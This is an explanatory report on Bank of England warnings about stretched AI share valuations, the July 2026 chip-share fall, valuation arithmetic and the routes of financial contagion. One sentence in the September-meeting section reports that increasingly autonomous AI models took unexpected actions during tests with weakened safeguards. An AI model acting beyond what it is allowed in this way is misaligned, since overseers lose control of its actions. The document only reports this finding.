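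The committee gave no numbers for any of these judgements. Its wording would fit a rise in the chance from 5% to 6% or from 5% to 30%. Readers can see from the sequence which way the committee thought the danger was moving, but not how large it had become.

### October 2025 to March 2026

In October 2025 the committee judged that share prices looked "stretched" on several measures, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. The five largest companies in the S&P 500 made up close to 30% of its value, more than at any time in the past 50 years. The committee expected that if AI shares fell, anyone who held the whole index would be hurt.

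It also compared prices with those of the dot-com boom, and the result depended on the measure. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. Its inverse is an earnings yield, the yearly profit per dollar invested. At a CAPE of 40, for example, the yield is 2.5%. In October 2025 this yield was close to its lowest in 25 years and comparable to its level at the peak of the dot-com bubble. But the S&P 500 traded at 25 times the profits analysts expected over the next year, still below dot-com levels. CAPE uses past profits, so it makes a fast-growing company look expensive even if its growth lasts. The second measure uses forecasts, which make such a company look cheap even if its growth is about to stop.

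In the Record of that meeting, the Bank of England listed developments that could make investors less optimistic. AI might improve or spread more slowly than they hoped, or competition might increase. Shortages of power, data or raw materials might slow the industry. A technical breakthrough might also change how much infrastructure AI needed, which would hurt companies that expected to make their sales by building it. This last possibility resembles the worry about cheap open models that Fortune reported in July, and it concerns the kind of company whose shares fell most.

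The committee repeated the warning in December, when the Bank of England described many valuations as "materially stretched", again with technology companies in particular.

By the March meeting, the US and Israel were at war with Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had almost stopped. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published in April, valuations of AI-focused US technology companies were "particularly stretched". Investors had sold some hyperscalers' shares early in the year because they worried about how much the companies would have to borrow and whether the spending would pay off. The committee thought the war could add to those worries, since data centres and the factories that supply them use a lot of energy. It also noted that hedge funds' prime brokerage balances were at a record.

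In March the committee wanted banks and funds to be able to survive a fall whenever one came. It asked them to test themselves against sudden large price moves, including moves in assets that don't usually fall together. It wasn't telling investors when to sell, and its warning would have been poor advice for that purpose. The SOX almost doubled between the end of March and its June record, and even at its July low it was about 37% above its end-March level.

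### The June forecast

The committee met on 26 June, four days after the SOX reached its all-time high, and the Bank published the Record on 7 July, after the first sharp drop in chip shares. But the committee described AI shares as having risen and did not mention a fall, so the text does not seem to have been written with hindsight.

The Bank of England's forecast was conditional. AI companies' valuations depended on strong profit growth, which in turn depended on building enough infrastructure, continuing to find finance and persuading customers to adopt AI. According to the Bank's published account, the committee thought "a reassessment of these prospects could trigger a fall in equity prices". In the summary, high concentration, momentum trades and leverage "might" then make the fall worse. The fuller account of the discussion uses "would", which is a stronger claim and easier to test.

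The committee was roughly right about the trigger. Investors began to doubt how long the suppliers' sales could keep growing so fast. However, no wave of lower profit forecasts came first, and brokers were still raising their price targets for chipmakers in early July. If investors' unspoken doubts count as a reassessment, almost any fall in AI shares could be attributed to one, so the committee deserves little credit for this part.

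The Bank's forecast about concentration was right for South Korea's KOSPI but not for the S&P 500. Samsung and SK Hynix made up more than half of the KOSPI, so their losses pulled the whole index down. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500, but it ended July only 0.1% lower. A concentrated index falls steeply only if its biggest companies fall together, and in July Microsoft and Amazon rose while chipmakers fell. The committee had largely treated AI companies as one group. In March, its example of AI shares under pressure was the hyperscalers, which held up best in July.

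The committee was much more accurate about momentum trades. It had warned that investors with similar positions could worsen price swings as markets fell. In the last week of July, momentum shares swung wildly while the S&P 500 hardly moved.

The committee's warning about leverage was its other clear success, and the more impressive one because it was so specific. The committee had pointed to hedge funds' borrowing and the rapid growth of leveraged ETFs, neither of which it had connected with AI shares in October. A month after the warning, margin calls were forcing Situational Awareness to sell, and leveraged Korean funds were selling billions of dollars of shares into a falling market. The committee had also worried about prime brokers, but Situational Awareness repaid its lenders.

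The June discussion also covered government bonds. If investors came to expect less profit from AI, they might also expect slower economic growth, and countries that had counted on faster growth would need to borrow more. Bond buyers would then demand higher yields. US yields did reach their highest since 2007 at the end of July, but because investors were worried about inflation and heavy government borrowing. If doubts about AI had been the cause, yields should have fallen on 30 July, when chip shares jumped, but the 30-year yield rose again that day.

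The forecast also gave no probability or size for a fall, and the committee's headline judgements didn't mention South Korea, where concentration and leverage did the most damage.

In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England said that weak points the committee had already identified had amplified some market moves since July, but that little of the trouble had spread between markets and the UK financial system had been resilient. That is also a fair account of July itself, though the Bank's assessment covers much more than that month. Investors' expectations of AI profits swung repeatedly over the period, and the Bank's market contacts suggested that hedge funds cutting their leverage had helped push up French government bond yields.

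### The September meeting

Press accounts of the September Record put more weight on interest rates than on share prices. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the committee thought linked weak points had become more likely to cause trouble since its previous meeting. Government bond yields in several advanced economies had reached levels not seen since 2008. Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, reports that the war in the Middle East had made a simultaneous collapse in credit and share markets more likely through its effects on energy prices and borrowing costs.

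The danger had grown even though the fall had shrunk Korea's leveraged ETFs and led some hedge funds to borrow less. One reason was higher yields, which make existing debts harder to refinance and future profits less valuable, whoever holds the shares. AI companies had also borrowed more. In June the committee had called their outstanding debt at the start of 2026 relatively modest, but they and related businesses had issued about $450 billion more by early September.

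The committee was fairly calm about how the financial system had coped so far, saying it had been resilient to higher yields and that "market adjustments have been mostly ...". The committee was probably thinking mainly of bond markets, since Financial News reports the phrase together with the remark about yields. It would be a strange description of Korean shares, which fell 10.8% on one day in July and rose 17.9% on another. The committee was still wary of UK government bonds, known as gilts, because hedge funds' leverage in them was stable but high and a sharp adjustment remained possible.

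The Bank also raised concerns about AI that were separate from share prices. In the third quarter, increasingly autonomous AI models had taken unexpected actions during tests with weakened safeguards. The committee had already discussed in July how advanced models could increase the risk of cyberattacks and disrupted services at banks. Such failures could cause serious trouble even if AI shares never fell again, so a report that the Bank has become more worried about "AI risk" may not be about markets.

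Ten days earlier, the US central bank had heard a more reassuring account of share prices from the manager of its market operations. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that the manager attributed all of the year's rise in share prices to strong actual and expected profits. Prices had fallen relative to those profits, and companies that benefit directly from AI infrastructure spending had done better than the rest of the market since the previous meeting. But that meeting was on 29 July, the day the SOX closed at its low, so almost any recovery measured from then would look good.

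The two central banks may not have disagreed much. The FPC had accepted in June that higher profits explained part of the rise in share prices. It worried that much of the remaining value depended on profits that companies had yet to earn.

### Was July a yardstick?

"A sharper correction could follow" is a reasonable summary of the committee's worry, but not a quotation. Neither Financial News nor Lyon quotes the committee comparing a future fall with July's, and neither attributes to it any figure for the July fall or the recovery.

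The committee therefore most likely used July as a recent example, if at all, and not as a numerical benchmark. It usually names what it is comparing markets with. In March, for instance, it noted that energy prices and financial markets had moved less than in its 2025 stress test of the banks. If the September Record had contained a similar comparison with July, reporters would have had good reason to print it.

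July's fall would also be hard to use as a benchmark, because the KOSPI lost 38% between mid-June and its low while the S&P 500 lost almost nothing over the month. Almost any correction in the S&P 500 would be sharper than July's, but a sharper one in Korean shares would be among the worst falls in that market's history.

The Bank of England's July 2026 report describes a hypothetical fall of 45% over six quarters for US shares as a whole. Spread evenly, that is only about 3.3% a month, much slower than chipmakers' fall in July. It would be sharper in the sense of being far deeper, and it would affect many more companies. If AI companies make up half of the market and the other half loses 20%, AI shares would have to lose 70% for the whole market to fall 45%.

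In September, the committee was mainly concerned that shares and credit might fall together. That concern is more about how widely a fall spreads across markets than how fast or deep it is. On that reading, a 25% fall in US shares that also made it hard for companies to borrow could be worse for the UK than another 38% fall in Seoul.

### Why the banks' buffer stayed at 2%

The committee left the UK countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) at 2% in September, as it had in October, March and June. Bank capital is money that shareholders have put into a bank or the bank has kept from past profits. The bank doesn't have to repay this money, so the money can absorb losses. Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan for more than a safe one. The CCyB is an extra requirement that the committee can raise in good times and cut in bad ones. For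 a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted UK lending, a 2% buffer means £2 billion of capital.

The benefit comes from being able to cut it. Suppose a bank has £13 billion of capital against £100 billion of such lending and must keep that 13% ratio. If it loses £1 billion in a recession, it has £12 billion left, which supports only about £92 billion of lending at 13%. It might respond by refusing new loans just when businesses need them. If the FPC cuts the buffer from 2% to 1%, the bank needs only 12% and can carry on lending as before. (The example uses 13% because the committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's main capital requirements to around that level in December 2025, from around 14%.)

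There was a case for raising the buffer in September. The committee thought the danger had grown, and banks could afford more capital, as they were earning a 17.1% annual return on tangible equity (shareholders' equity excluding items such as goodwill). But more capital makes lending more expensive. The committee judged that banks already had enough capital and plenty of cash and easily sold assets, while their loan losses remained low.

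The buffer is also poorly suited to dealing with a fall in AI shares. The FPC sets it according to possible losses on banks' UK lending, but most of these shares, and most of the investors who borrowed to buy them, are abroad. The committee regards 2% as neutral, which already leaves room for a cut. Keeping the buffer at that level doesn't contradict the warning about markets.

The committee's plans for the leverage ratio are harder to reconcile with that warning. The ratio limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital, regardless of how risky the assets are. In June the FPC said it planned to consult on loosening parts of this regime. Financial News reports that the changes could raise the borrowing capacity of UK banks with large market businesses by about 5%. The FPC itself thought the changes could increase hedge funds' leverage through prime brokers and make sharp falls in share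 prices more likely.

So the committee was considering a change that it judged could encourage the kind of borrowing that had deepened the July fall. Its reasons included more lending to households and businesses and better-functioning markets for sterling assets. The Bank expected to consult on the change in early 2027, so it had not made it by September.

### Bailey's own remarks

Andrew Bailey sits on the FPC as Governor, but his interviews are not committee decisions. Between the committee's June and September meetings, he said more than it did. Alencar (2026), in *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*, reported that at the end of August he again called AI pricing "stretched" and listed it as a risk to markets, along with heavy government borrowing and problems in private credit.

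On 1 October, the day after the Record came out, the BBC asked Bailey about the chance of an AI bubble bursting. He said there might be "some correction of asset prices at some point", according to Dina. He also said the Bank expected "some shocks" to markets and had to make sure the financial system could withstand them. This is milder than The News International's headline, *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Bailey did not say how large a correction might be or when it might come, and almost any share market will have one at some point.

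He also argued that investors were pricing every AI company as if it would succeed, although history suggested that some would not. He said that Netscape, not Google, had been the first leader in internet search, and that nobody could remember it now. Netscape was in fact best known for its web browser, but it did lead an early internet market and later lost its lead.

Suppose four companies compete for a business that will be worth $400 billion to one of them and nothing to the others. If each has an equal chance, each is worth $100 billion today. If investors treat every company as the likely winner and pay $300 billion for each, the four cost $1.2 trillion. Investors as a group then lose $800 billion, even if AI does everything they hoped it would.

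This argument fits companies that compete to sell AI models or cloud services. It fits memory makers less well, because they can sell to both the eventual winners and the losers for as long as all of them keep building. Yet memory makers' shares fell the most in July.

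## Do earnings justify the price of AI shares?

Earnings justify the price of most large AI-linked shares only if profits stay close to their 2026 levels or keep growing. In early November 2026 the S&P 500 was cheaper relative to forecast profits than its ten-year average, and much cheaper than in 2000. But those forecasts assume that a few cloud companies will keep spending at a rate that has already used up the spare cash of at least two of them.

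### How a small change of view moves a price

A share gives its owner a claim on the cash that a company will produce for as long as it exists. Investors pay less for cash that comes later, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait and because the cash may never arrive. The yearly return they require is the discount rate. If a company's cash flow grows at a steady rate forever, the formula for its value is short:

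price = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

This is the sum of an endless series. If C is next year's cash flow, r the discount rate and g the growth rate, the first year's cash is worth C ÷ (1 + r) today, the second year's is worth C(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)², and so on. Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r), and the series adds up to C ÷ (r − g) as long as g is smaller than r.

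| Discount rate | Growth rate | Price, as a multiple of next year's cash flow | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 33 | |
| 8% | 4% | 25 | −25% |
| 8.5% | 5% | 29 | −14% |
| 8.5% | 4% | 22 | −33% |

An investor who lowers one estimate by a point and raises another by half a point moves from the first row to the last. The share is then worth a third less to that investor, although the company's current profits haven't changed.

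The multiple is so sensitive because most of the value comes from cash flows far in the future. In the first row, the first ten years of cash flow account for only about a quarter of the price. Nobody knows much about a chipmaker's profits in the late 2030s, so reasonable growth forecasts can easily differ by a percentage point.

Andrew Bailey warned in Zurich on 9 November that investors may be counting on gains that come late or not at all, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). At a discount rate of 8%, a three-year delay to all of a company's cash flow reduces its value by 21%.

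The result is similar if growth starts fast and then slows, which is a more realistic description of an AI company in 2026 than steady growth. If cash flow grows 30% a year for five years and 5% a year after that, the company is worth about 97 times this year's cash flow at a discount rate of 8%. If the fast growth lasts only three years, it is worth about 65 times, again a third less. Investors were arguing about a similar question in July, when they doubted how long the suppliers' boom could last.

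The formula also gives the growth a buyer must expect at a given price and discount rate. The next table uses end-of-June ratios of price to expected profit and a discount rate of 8%. It assumes, for simplicity, that companies could pay out all their profit as cash.

| | Price ÷ expected profit | Growth the price implies, every year forever |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | 8.1 | −4.3% |
| Sandisk | 12.0 | −0.3% |
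| S&P 500 | 20.3 | 3.1% |
| Applied Materials | 47.3 | 5.9% |
| Intel | 103.8 | 7.0% |

Chipmakers have to reinvest much of their profit, and investors probably want a return of more than 8% from such risky shares, so the true implied growth rates are higher. The order of the companies is still informative. Buyers of Micron were already allowing for shrinking profits, while buyers of Intel needed many years of rapid growth to justify the price.

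By this arithmetic, if long-run growth were one percentage point lower, Intel's value would fall by about half and Sandisk's by about a tenth. Yet Sandisk lost almost half its value in July, which a small change in long-run growth can't explain. Investors must have lowered their estimate of the profits themselves, or forced sellers must have pushed the price below what most investors thought the shares were worth. A low ratio of price to profit gives investors little protection if the profit is at the peak of a boom.

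### The valuation measures, beside those of 2000

The Bank of England compares share prices with past profits, with forecast profits and with the return on government bonds. In late 2026 these comparisons gave quite different results.

| S&P 500 | Latest reading | Dot-com boom |
|---|---|---|
| Price ÷ average profit of the past ten years (CAPE) | 40.3 (September 2026) | 44.2 (late 1999) |
| Price ÷ forecast profit for the next 12 months (forward P/E) | 17.7 (5 November 2026) | above 25 |
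| Forecast profit per $100 invested, minus the ten-year US government bond yield | about +0.8 points (early November 2026) | below −2 points (early 2000) |

Shares look almost as expensive on the CAPE ratio as they did in the dot-com boom. *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) reports a September reading of 40.3, the highest since late 1999, compared with an average of 32.6 over the previous ten years.

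Valuations are a poor guide to when prices will fall. Leger found that they have little power to predict returns over the next one to five years, but using a CAPE-based model, he estimates that the S&P 500 will return only 1.3% a year over the next 16. At that rate, $100 grows to about $123. The estimate can't show whether to expect a crash followed by a strong recovery or 16 years of weak returns, since either could produce this result.

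By contrast, the S&P 500's forward P/E suggests that the market is not expensive, because it is below its recent averages. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) cites the market commentator Charlie Bilello, who put the average at 19.8 over five years and 19.1 over ten. The site says that anyone who calls the market expensive is using out-of-date figures.

The dot-com entry for this measure is a minimum, because the Bank of England said its October 2025 reading of 25 was below dot-com levels. The Bank's series seems to run a few points higher than the one Bilello used, which would exaggerate the gap with 2000. But adding three points to the latest reading to adjust for this still gives less than 21, which is below the dot-com minimum.

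Shares look more expensive on CAPE than on the forward P/E because expected profits are more than twice the average of the past decade. For example, if a company earned $10 a share for nine years and $40 in the tenth, a share price of $400 would be 10 times its latest profit but about 31 times its ten-year average of $13. Whether the shares seem cheap or very expensive depends on whether an investor expects annual profits to stay at $40 a share or fall back to $13.

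Shares look less attractive compared with bonds than the forward P/E alone suggests. At 17.7 times profit, $100 of shares earns about $5.65 a year. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.86% in early November, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article on an AI-assisted news site. Shareholders were getting only about 0.8 percentage points extra for taking much more risk. The true reward is larger, because profits tend to rise with inflation while a bond's payments are fixed. In early 2000, when ten-year bonds yielded more than 6%, shares earned less than bonds on this measure.

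The Bank's version is the excess CAPE yield, the yearly profit implied by CAPE minus the inflation-adjusted yield on government bonds. In July the Bank reported that it was edging down towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. The extra return was also very low by historical standards when the Bank used profits forecast for three years ahead. Even without the 30 shares most affected by AI, the excess CAPE yield was around its lowest since 2007, so high prices were not confined to AI companies. AI companies were still more expensive than the rest. In October 2025 their median forward P/E was 31, against 19 for the broader index, according to the Bank's *All chips in!*.

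### The case that profits support the prices

By 21 October 2026, the S&P 500 had risen 13.3% since the start of the year while forecast profits had risen 31%, so its forward P/E had fallen 13.5%. Yardeni Research calculated these figures, which appear in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). Buyers were therefore paying less for the same expected profits, whereas in a typical bubble they pay more and more.

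Company results from the autumn support this argument. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, and its net profit was $65.3 billion, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company kept 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. Its revenue was 42% higher than in the quarter to April, so the July fall in its share price was not followed by a visible fall in orders.

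Sales of AI itself were growing even faster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Both companies rent a lot of computing power, so their sales help pay for the data centres. The cloud companies' own revenue was already growing by around 45% a year in the summer.

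Forecasts of future spending have also kept rising. In December 2025, analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2028 to be less than $600 billion. The Bank of England found that by June 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion.

A common objection to these profit figures is that they come from analysts, who tend to be too optimistic. According to FactSet data in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026), forecasts made a year ahead have been 5.9% too high on average over the past 25 years. Analysts expected the S&P 500's companies to earn $427.70 a share in 2027, 16.5% more than in 2026. If that forecast were too high by the average amount, 2027 profits would be about $403 a share, still about 10% higher than in 2026, and a forward P/E of 17.7 would rise only to about 18.7.

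An investor who worries about a crash cares mostly about the years when analysts' forecasts were too high, rather than the average miss. Forecasts were too high in 16 of the 25 years and presumably too low in most of the others. For the average over all 25 years to be 5.9%, the forecasts in those 16 years must have been too high by at least 9% on average, and in some years by much more.

Some of the 2026 rise in forecast profits also comes from the forecast period moving forward. The forecasts cover the next 12 months, which meant 2026 at the start of the year but mostly 2027 by early November. Since analysts expected profits to grow 16.5% between those years, moving the period forward by ten months raises the forecast by about 14% even if nobody changes an estimate. Bilello put the total rise at 34%, which leaves about 18% from analysts raising their estimates for the same period, still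 a large upgrade for a single year.

### Why record profits can come with shrinking cash

The valuation formula uses cash, but a P/E uses profit, and the two differ most when companies are building a lot. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on servers it expects to use for five years. It pays the $100 billion now but records the cost as depreciation of $20 billion a year. If the suppliers make a $50 billion profit on the sale, they report all of it at once.

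In the first year, the combined profits of the buyer and its suppliers therefore rise by $30 billion. In each of the next four years, depreciation reduces them by $20 billion. Over the five years, the companies are $50 billion worse off unless customers pay to use the servers. As long as spending grows quickly, profits from new sales exceed depreciation on earlier purchases, and the profits of an index that contains both buyers and suppliers look excellent. This is the best reason to distrust a forward P/E of 17.7, because part of the forecast profit comes from the building boom and would shrink even if spending only levelled off.

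AI spending is reducing the cloud companies' free cash flow. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion combined in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). In July the Bank of England showed that the five hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was declining, with further declines forecast. By October the AI build-out had pushed Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow below zero, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The hyperscalers have covered some of the shortfall by borrowing, and Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank estimate that they will sell over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026.

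If the assets the companies bought for $740 billion in 2026 last five years on average, they must bring in about $185 billion a year from customers, after electricity, staff and other running costs, to give the owners a return of 8% a year. If they last eight years, about $129 billion a year is enough. Assets bought in later years would have to bring in additional income to cover their own cost.

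OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. Comparing this with the $740 billion of spending is only a rough guide. Cloud companies have many other customers, they use AI to sell more advertising, and some of the $740 billion has nothing to do with AI. Buildings also last much longer than chips. But the gap is wide enough that the spending depends heavily on revenue that doesn't exist yet.

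Optimists point out that the cloud companies are choosing to build ahead of demand and could stop. This is a good defence of Microsoft or Amazon shares, because halving capital expenditure would restore those companies' free cash flow within months. It is a terrible defence of Nvidia, Micron or Applied Materials, whose sales would fall at the same time. Investors who buy the suppliers' shares at current prices are assuming that heavy spending will continue, while those who buy the cloud companies' shares are assuming that it will pay off or stop. People who argue about whether "AI shares" are too expensive often overlook this conflict.

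### Are the final customers there?

The biggest AI developers are growing, but most don't cover their costs. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. At the end of November its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

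The $70 billion that many outlets reported in September counted sales through partners in full, so the $50 billion figure does not represent a drop. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is a yearly pace of $40 billion, so OpenAI must have grown quickly until about the end of September and then stalled. OpenAI describes itself as rapidly growing, and two flat months are weak evidence about a company that nearly tripled its revenue in a year, but they matter because its spending plans leave little room for a pause in growth.

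Anthropic's results offer evidence for both sides. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and it went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. That loss is about 3% of revenue, so the company is close to breaking even while growing at a rate that few businesses of its size have reached. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This gives its suppliers a huge order book, but it equals 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace. The suppliers will receive all of the money only if Anthropic keeps growing very fast or finds outside funding.

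The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand difficult to judge. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on renting that company's computers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has bought anything. The review doesn't estimate how much revenue is circular, but it also warns that valuations rest on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Anthropic's twelvefold growth would be hard to produce through circular financing, because most of the money flows to the cloud company and the developer receives only investment, which doesn't count as revenue.

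Falling prices could also reduce AI developers' revenue. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A developer whose prices fell that fast would lose 92% of its revenue in a year if it kept selling the same answers to the same customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues instead grew several times over, because customers bought far more and moved to better, more expensive models.

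Cheaper AI may even be necessary for the profit forecasts to come true. The Bank of England points out that complex jobs, such as those a model works through in many steps on its own, use much more computing and could become too expensive for wide use. Lower prices help with that, but they also make it easier for customers to switch to a cheaper rival. AI could therefore become a large business without producing large profits for the companies that now lead it.

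Businesses may also need time to trust AI and reorganise around it. In June, Pablo Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements, noted that studies of single tasks had found large gains in efficiency, but the effect on whole economies was still modest. He expected the wider gains to arrive eventually (Hernández de Cos, 2026, *Strengthening foundations for the future*). Even if he is right, a delay in those gains could mean that shares are priced a fifth too high.

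### Is it a bubble?

A bubble usually means that prices have risen above what any sensible forecast of cash flow could support, and that people keep buying because they expect to sell for more. Some trading in the first half of 2026 fits the second condition. The first is harder to establish because the leading chipmakers have earned enormous profits and sensible forecasts differ so much.

The sceptics' best historical argument is that past investment booms led to overbuilding. Hernández de Cos warned that companies may invest too much because each is trying to outspend its rivals and dominate the market. A cloud company that holds back risks losing its customers for good, so building may be the right choice for each company even if together they end up with too much capacity. In his speech, he compared AI spending with the US canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s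 and the dot-com boom. Canals, railways and the internet all proved useful, but many of the people who invested in them lost money.

Defenders of AI shares reply that nobody had overbuilt yet, because computing power was scarce in 2026 and even older chips were in strong demand. This is a good answer about the present, but past memory shortages raised prices, and the high prices paid for new factories that opened together. Charles Lemonides of Valueworks, who doubted that chipmakers could keep their margins, told Fortune that "the earnings explosion we've seen is just not sustainable". Analysts were still raising their forecasts for the following year when he said it, but those forecasts don't conflict with his view, because a memory boom can easily last another year and then end.

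The main new feature of this cycle is Micron's long-term contracts. Their price floors should soften a slump, but the contracts cover only part of the company's sales. On balance, the sceptics are more convincing about memory than about Nvidia or the cloud companies, because memory profits depend most on high prices. Those prices depend on a shortage that memory makers are spending heavily to end.

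Calling AI shares as a group a "bubble" is therefore too strong. The claim that their prices leave little room for disappointment is weaker but much better supported, and it is enough to justify the Bank of England's warning. Under the valuation formula, even a fairly priced share can lose a third of its value when investors change their assumptions by about one percentage point.

### What would settle the argument

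Much of the dispute depends on how long AI equipment stays useful. A company that spreads the cost of $100 billion of chips over five years records an expense of $20 billion a year, but over three years it records $33 billion a year. The Bank of England called the evidence mixed, because shortages keep old chips valuable while rapid innovation makes them obsolete. Rental prices for three- and four-year-old chips would be good evidence, especially once new ones are easy to buy. The cloud companies' reported profits are roughly right if those rents hold up, and too high if they collapse.

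Free cash flow in a year when capital expenditure grows slowly will be the most informative figure for the hyperscalers. If cloud revenue drove a recovery in cash flow, that would mean customers were paying for the data centres. A recovery that came only from cancelled orders would prove the sceptics right, and the cancellations would hurt suppliers badly.

Revenue from customers who receive no money from an AI developer's own suppliers would be more informative than the developer's total sales. It would also help to know whether developers' losses shrink relative to revenue as prices fall. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter and OpenAI did not, so it would be premature to judge AI developers as a group.

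The test for memory makers will come when new factories begin to ease the shortage, which Micron did not expect before 2028. If contract prices stayed well above the old norms through 2028, Lemonides and other sceptics would have been wrong about this cycle. Most of this evidence will not be available until after 2026, so until then investors have to price the shares on opinion. In November the Bank of England said uncertainty about how much AI investment would turn into earnings was one reason prices had been so volatile.

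## How could a larger fall spread through the financial system?

In July 2026 most of the losses fell on the people and funds that owned the shares. A larger fall would do more harm if it also caused losses at the banks that lend to those funds, forced sales of government bonds or stopped AI companies from borrowing. These problems could easily happen together, because the same hedge funds and banks are involved in several of them.

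| Route | In July 2026 | What would do more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Losses at prime brokers | Situational Awareness repaid its lenders | Several funds failing at once, with no buyer for their shares |
| Sales of government bonds | UK government bonds traded normally | Funds losing on shares and bonds together, or unable to renew their loans |
| AI companies' debt | Borrowing continued | AI companies needing new money just as lenders pulled back |
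| Government borrowing costs | Yields rose, mainly for other reasons | Lower growth forecasts while inflation stayed high |
| Credit for UK households and firms | The UK banking system held up | Bank losses on top of higher interest rates |

### Losses at prime brokers

A prime broker loses money when a hedge fund fails and its collateral sells for less than the loan. The fund in the earlier margin-call example had borrowed $200 against $300 of shares. If the shares fall 20%, they are worth $240. A broker that seizes them and sells at 10% below the market price gets $216, enough to cover the loan. If it has to accept 20% below the market price to sell quickly, it gets $192 and loses $8.

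According to the earlier reconstruction of Situational Awareness's finances, the fund owed about $15 billion against $20 billion of listed shares, so it had to sell the shares for at least 75% of their market value to repay the loans. Citadel paid a little under 90%, which was more than enough. But the lenders needed a buyer with a great deal of cash, and the price would probably have been lower if three or four similar funds had been selling the same shares that night.

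Some of July's biggest losers had also just had a very profitable half-year. Jane Street, a large trading firm, lost $15 billion in July, its first losing month since 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). It had still generated more than $40 billion over seven months, so it must have made over $55 billion in the first six. Situational Awareness also remained well up for the year. If a fall followed a poor half-year, the funds would have less of their own money to absorb losses before the banks lost any.

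The banks came through a severe episode in July, which Goldman Sachs called "one of the sharpest hedge fund de-grossing episodes of the past decade", as IBTimes' *Goldman Sachs Says Hedge Funds Had Their Worst Underperformed* (2026) reported. De-grossing means cutting both holdings and short positions. If prime brokers had been lending on very thin margins, that month should have exposed them.

A broker may not know how much a fund owes other lenders. *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026) explains that funds often spread their borrowing over several brokers and use structures in places such as the Cayman Islands, so no single bank or supervisor necessarily sees the whole position. Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021, had borrowed from several banks, and Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

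British banks finance hedge funds, so they are exposed to a fall in AI-linked shares even though most of those shares trade abroad. The Bank of England said some of the extra leverage the banks were providing by July was "synthetic". In a typical synthetic deal, the bank buys the shares itself and passes the gains and losses to the fund, which pays a fee. If the fund can't cover its losses, the bank is left holding shares that have fallen.

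The July fall gave banks little reason to lend less. In October, Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund demand for leverage drives Wall Street equities revenue* reported that hedge funds' borrowing, partly for AI bets, had pushed the largest banks' revenue from share trading and financing to record highs. Hedgeweek's *Trillion-dollar hedge fund borrowing boom drives Wall Street prime brokerage profits* lists Citadel and Millennium, which both bid for Situational Awareness's shares in July, among the borrowers. In a wider fall, the firms best placed to rescue a rival might be under pressure from their own lenders.

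### Hedge funds selling government bonds

Hedge funds that own shares often own government bonds too, and they buy many of those bonds with money borrowed in the repo market. In a repo, a fund sells a bond and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price, which makes the deal a short-term loan with the bond as collateral. In the popular basis trade, a fund buys a bond and sells a futures contract on it to profit from the gap between the two prices. The gap is so small that the trade is worth doing only with a lot of borrowed money.

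That borrowing can turn a modest loss on shares into a large sale of bonds. Suppose a fund holds £100 of UK government bonds (gilts), bought with £2 of its own money and £98 of borrowed money. It then loses money on shares and needs £1 in cash. Selling £1 of gilts would raise only 2p for the fund, because the rest would go to the repo lender. To raise the full £1, it has to sell £50 of gilts and repay £49.

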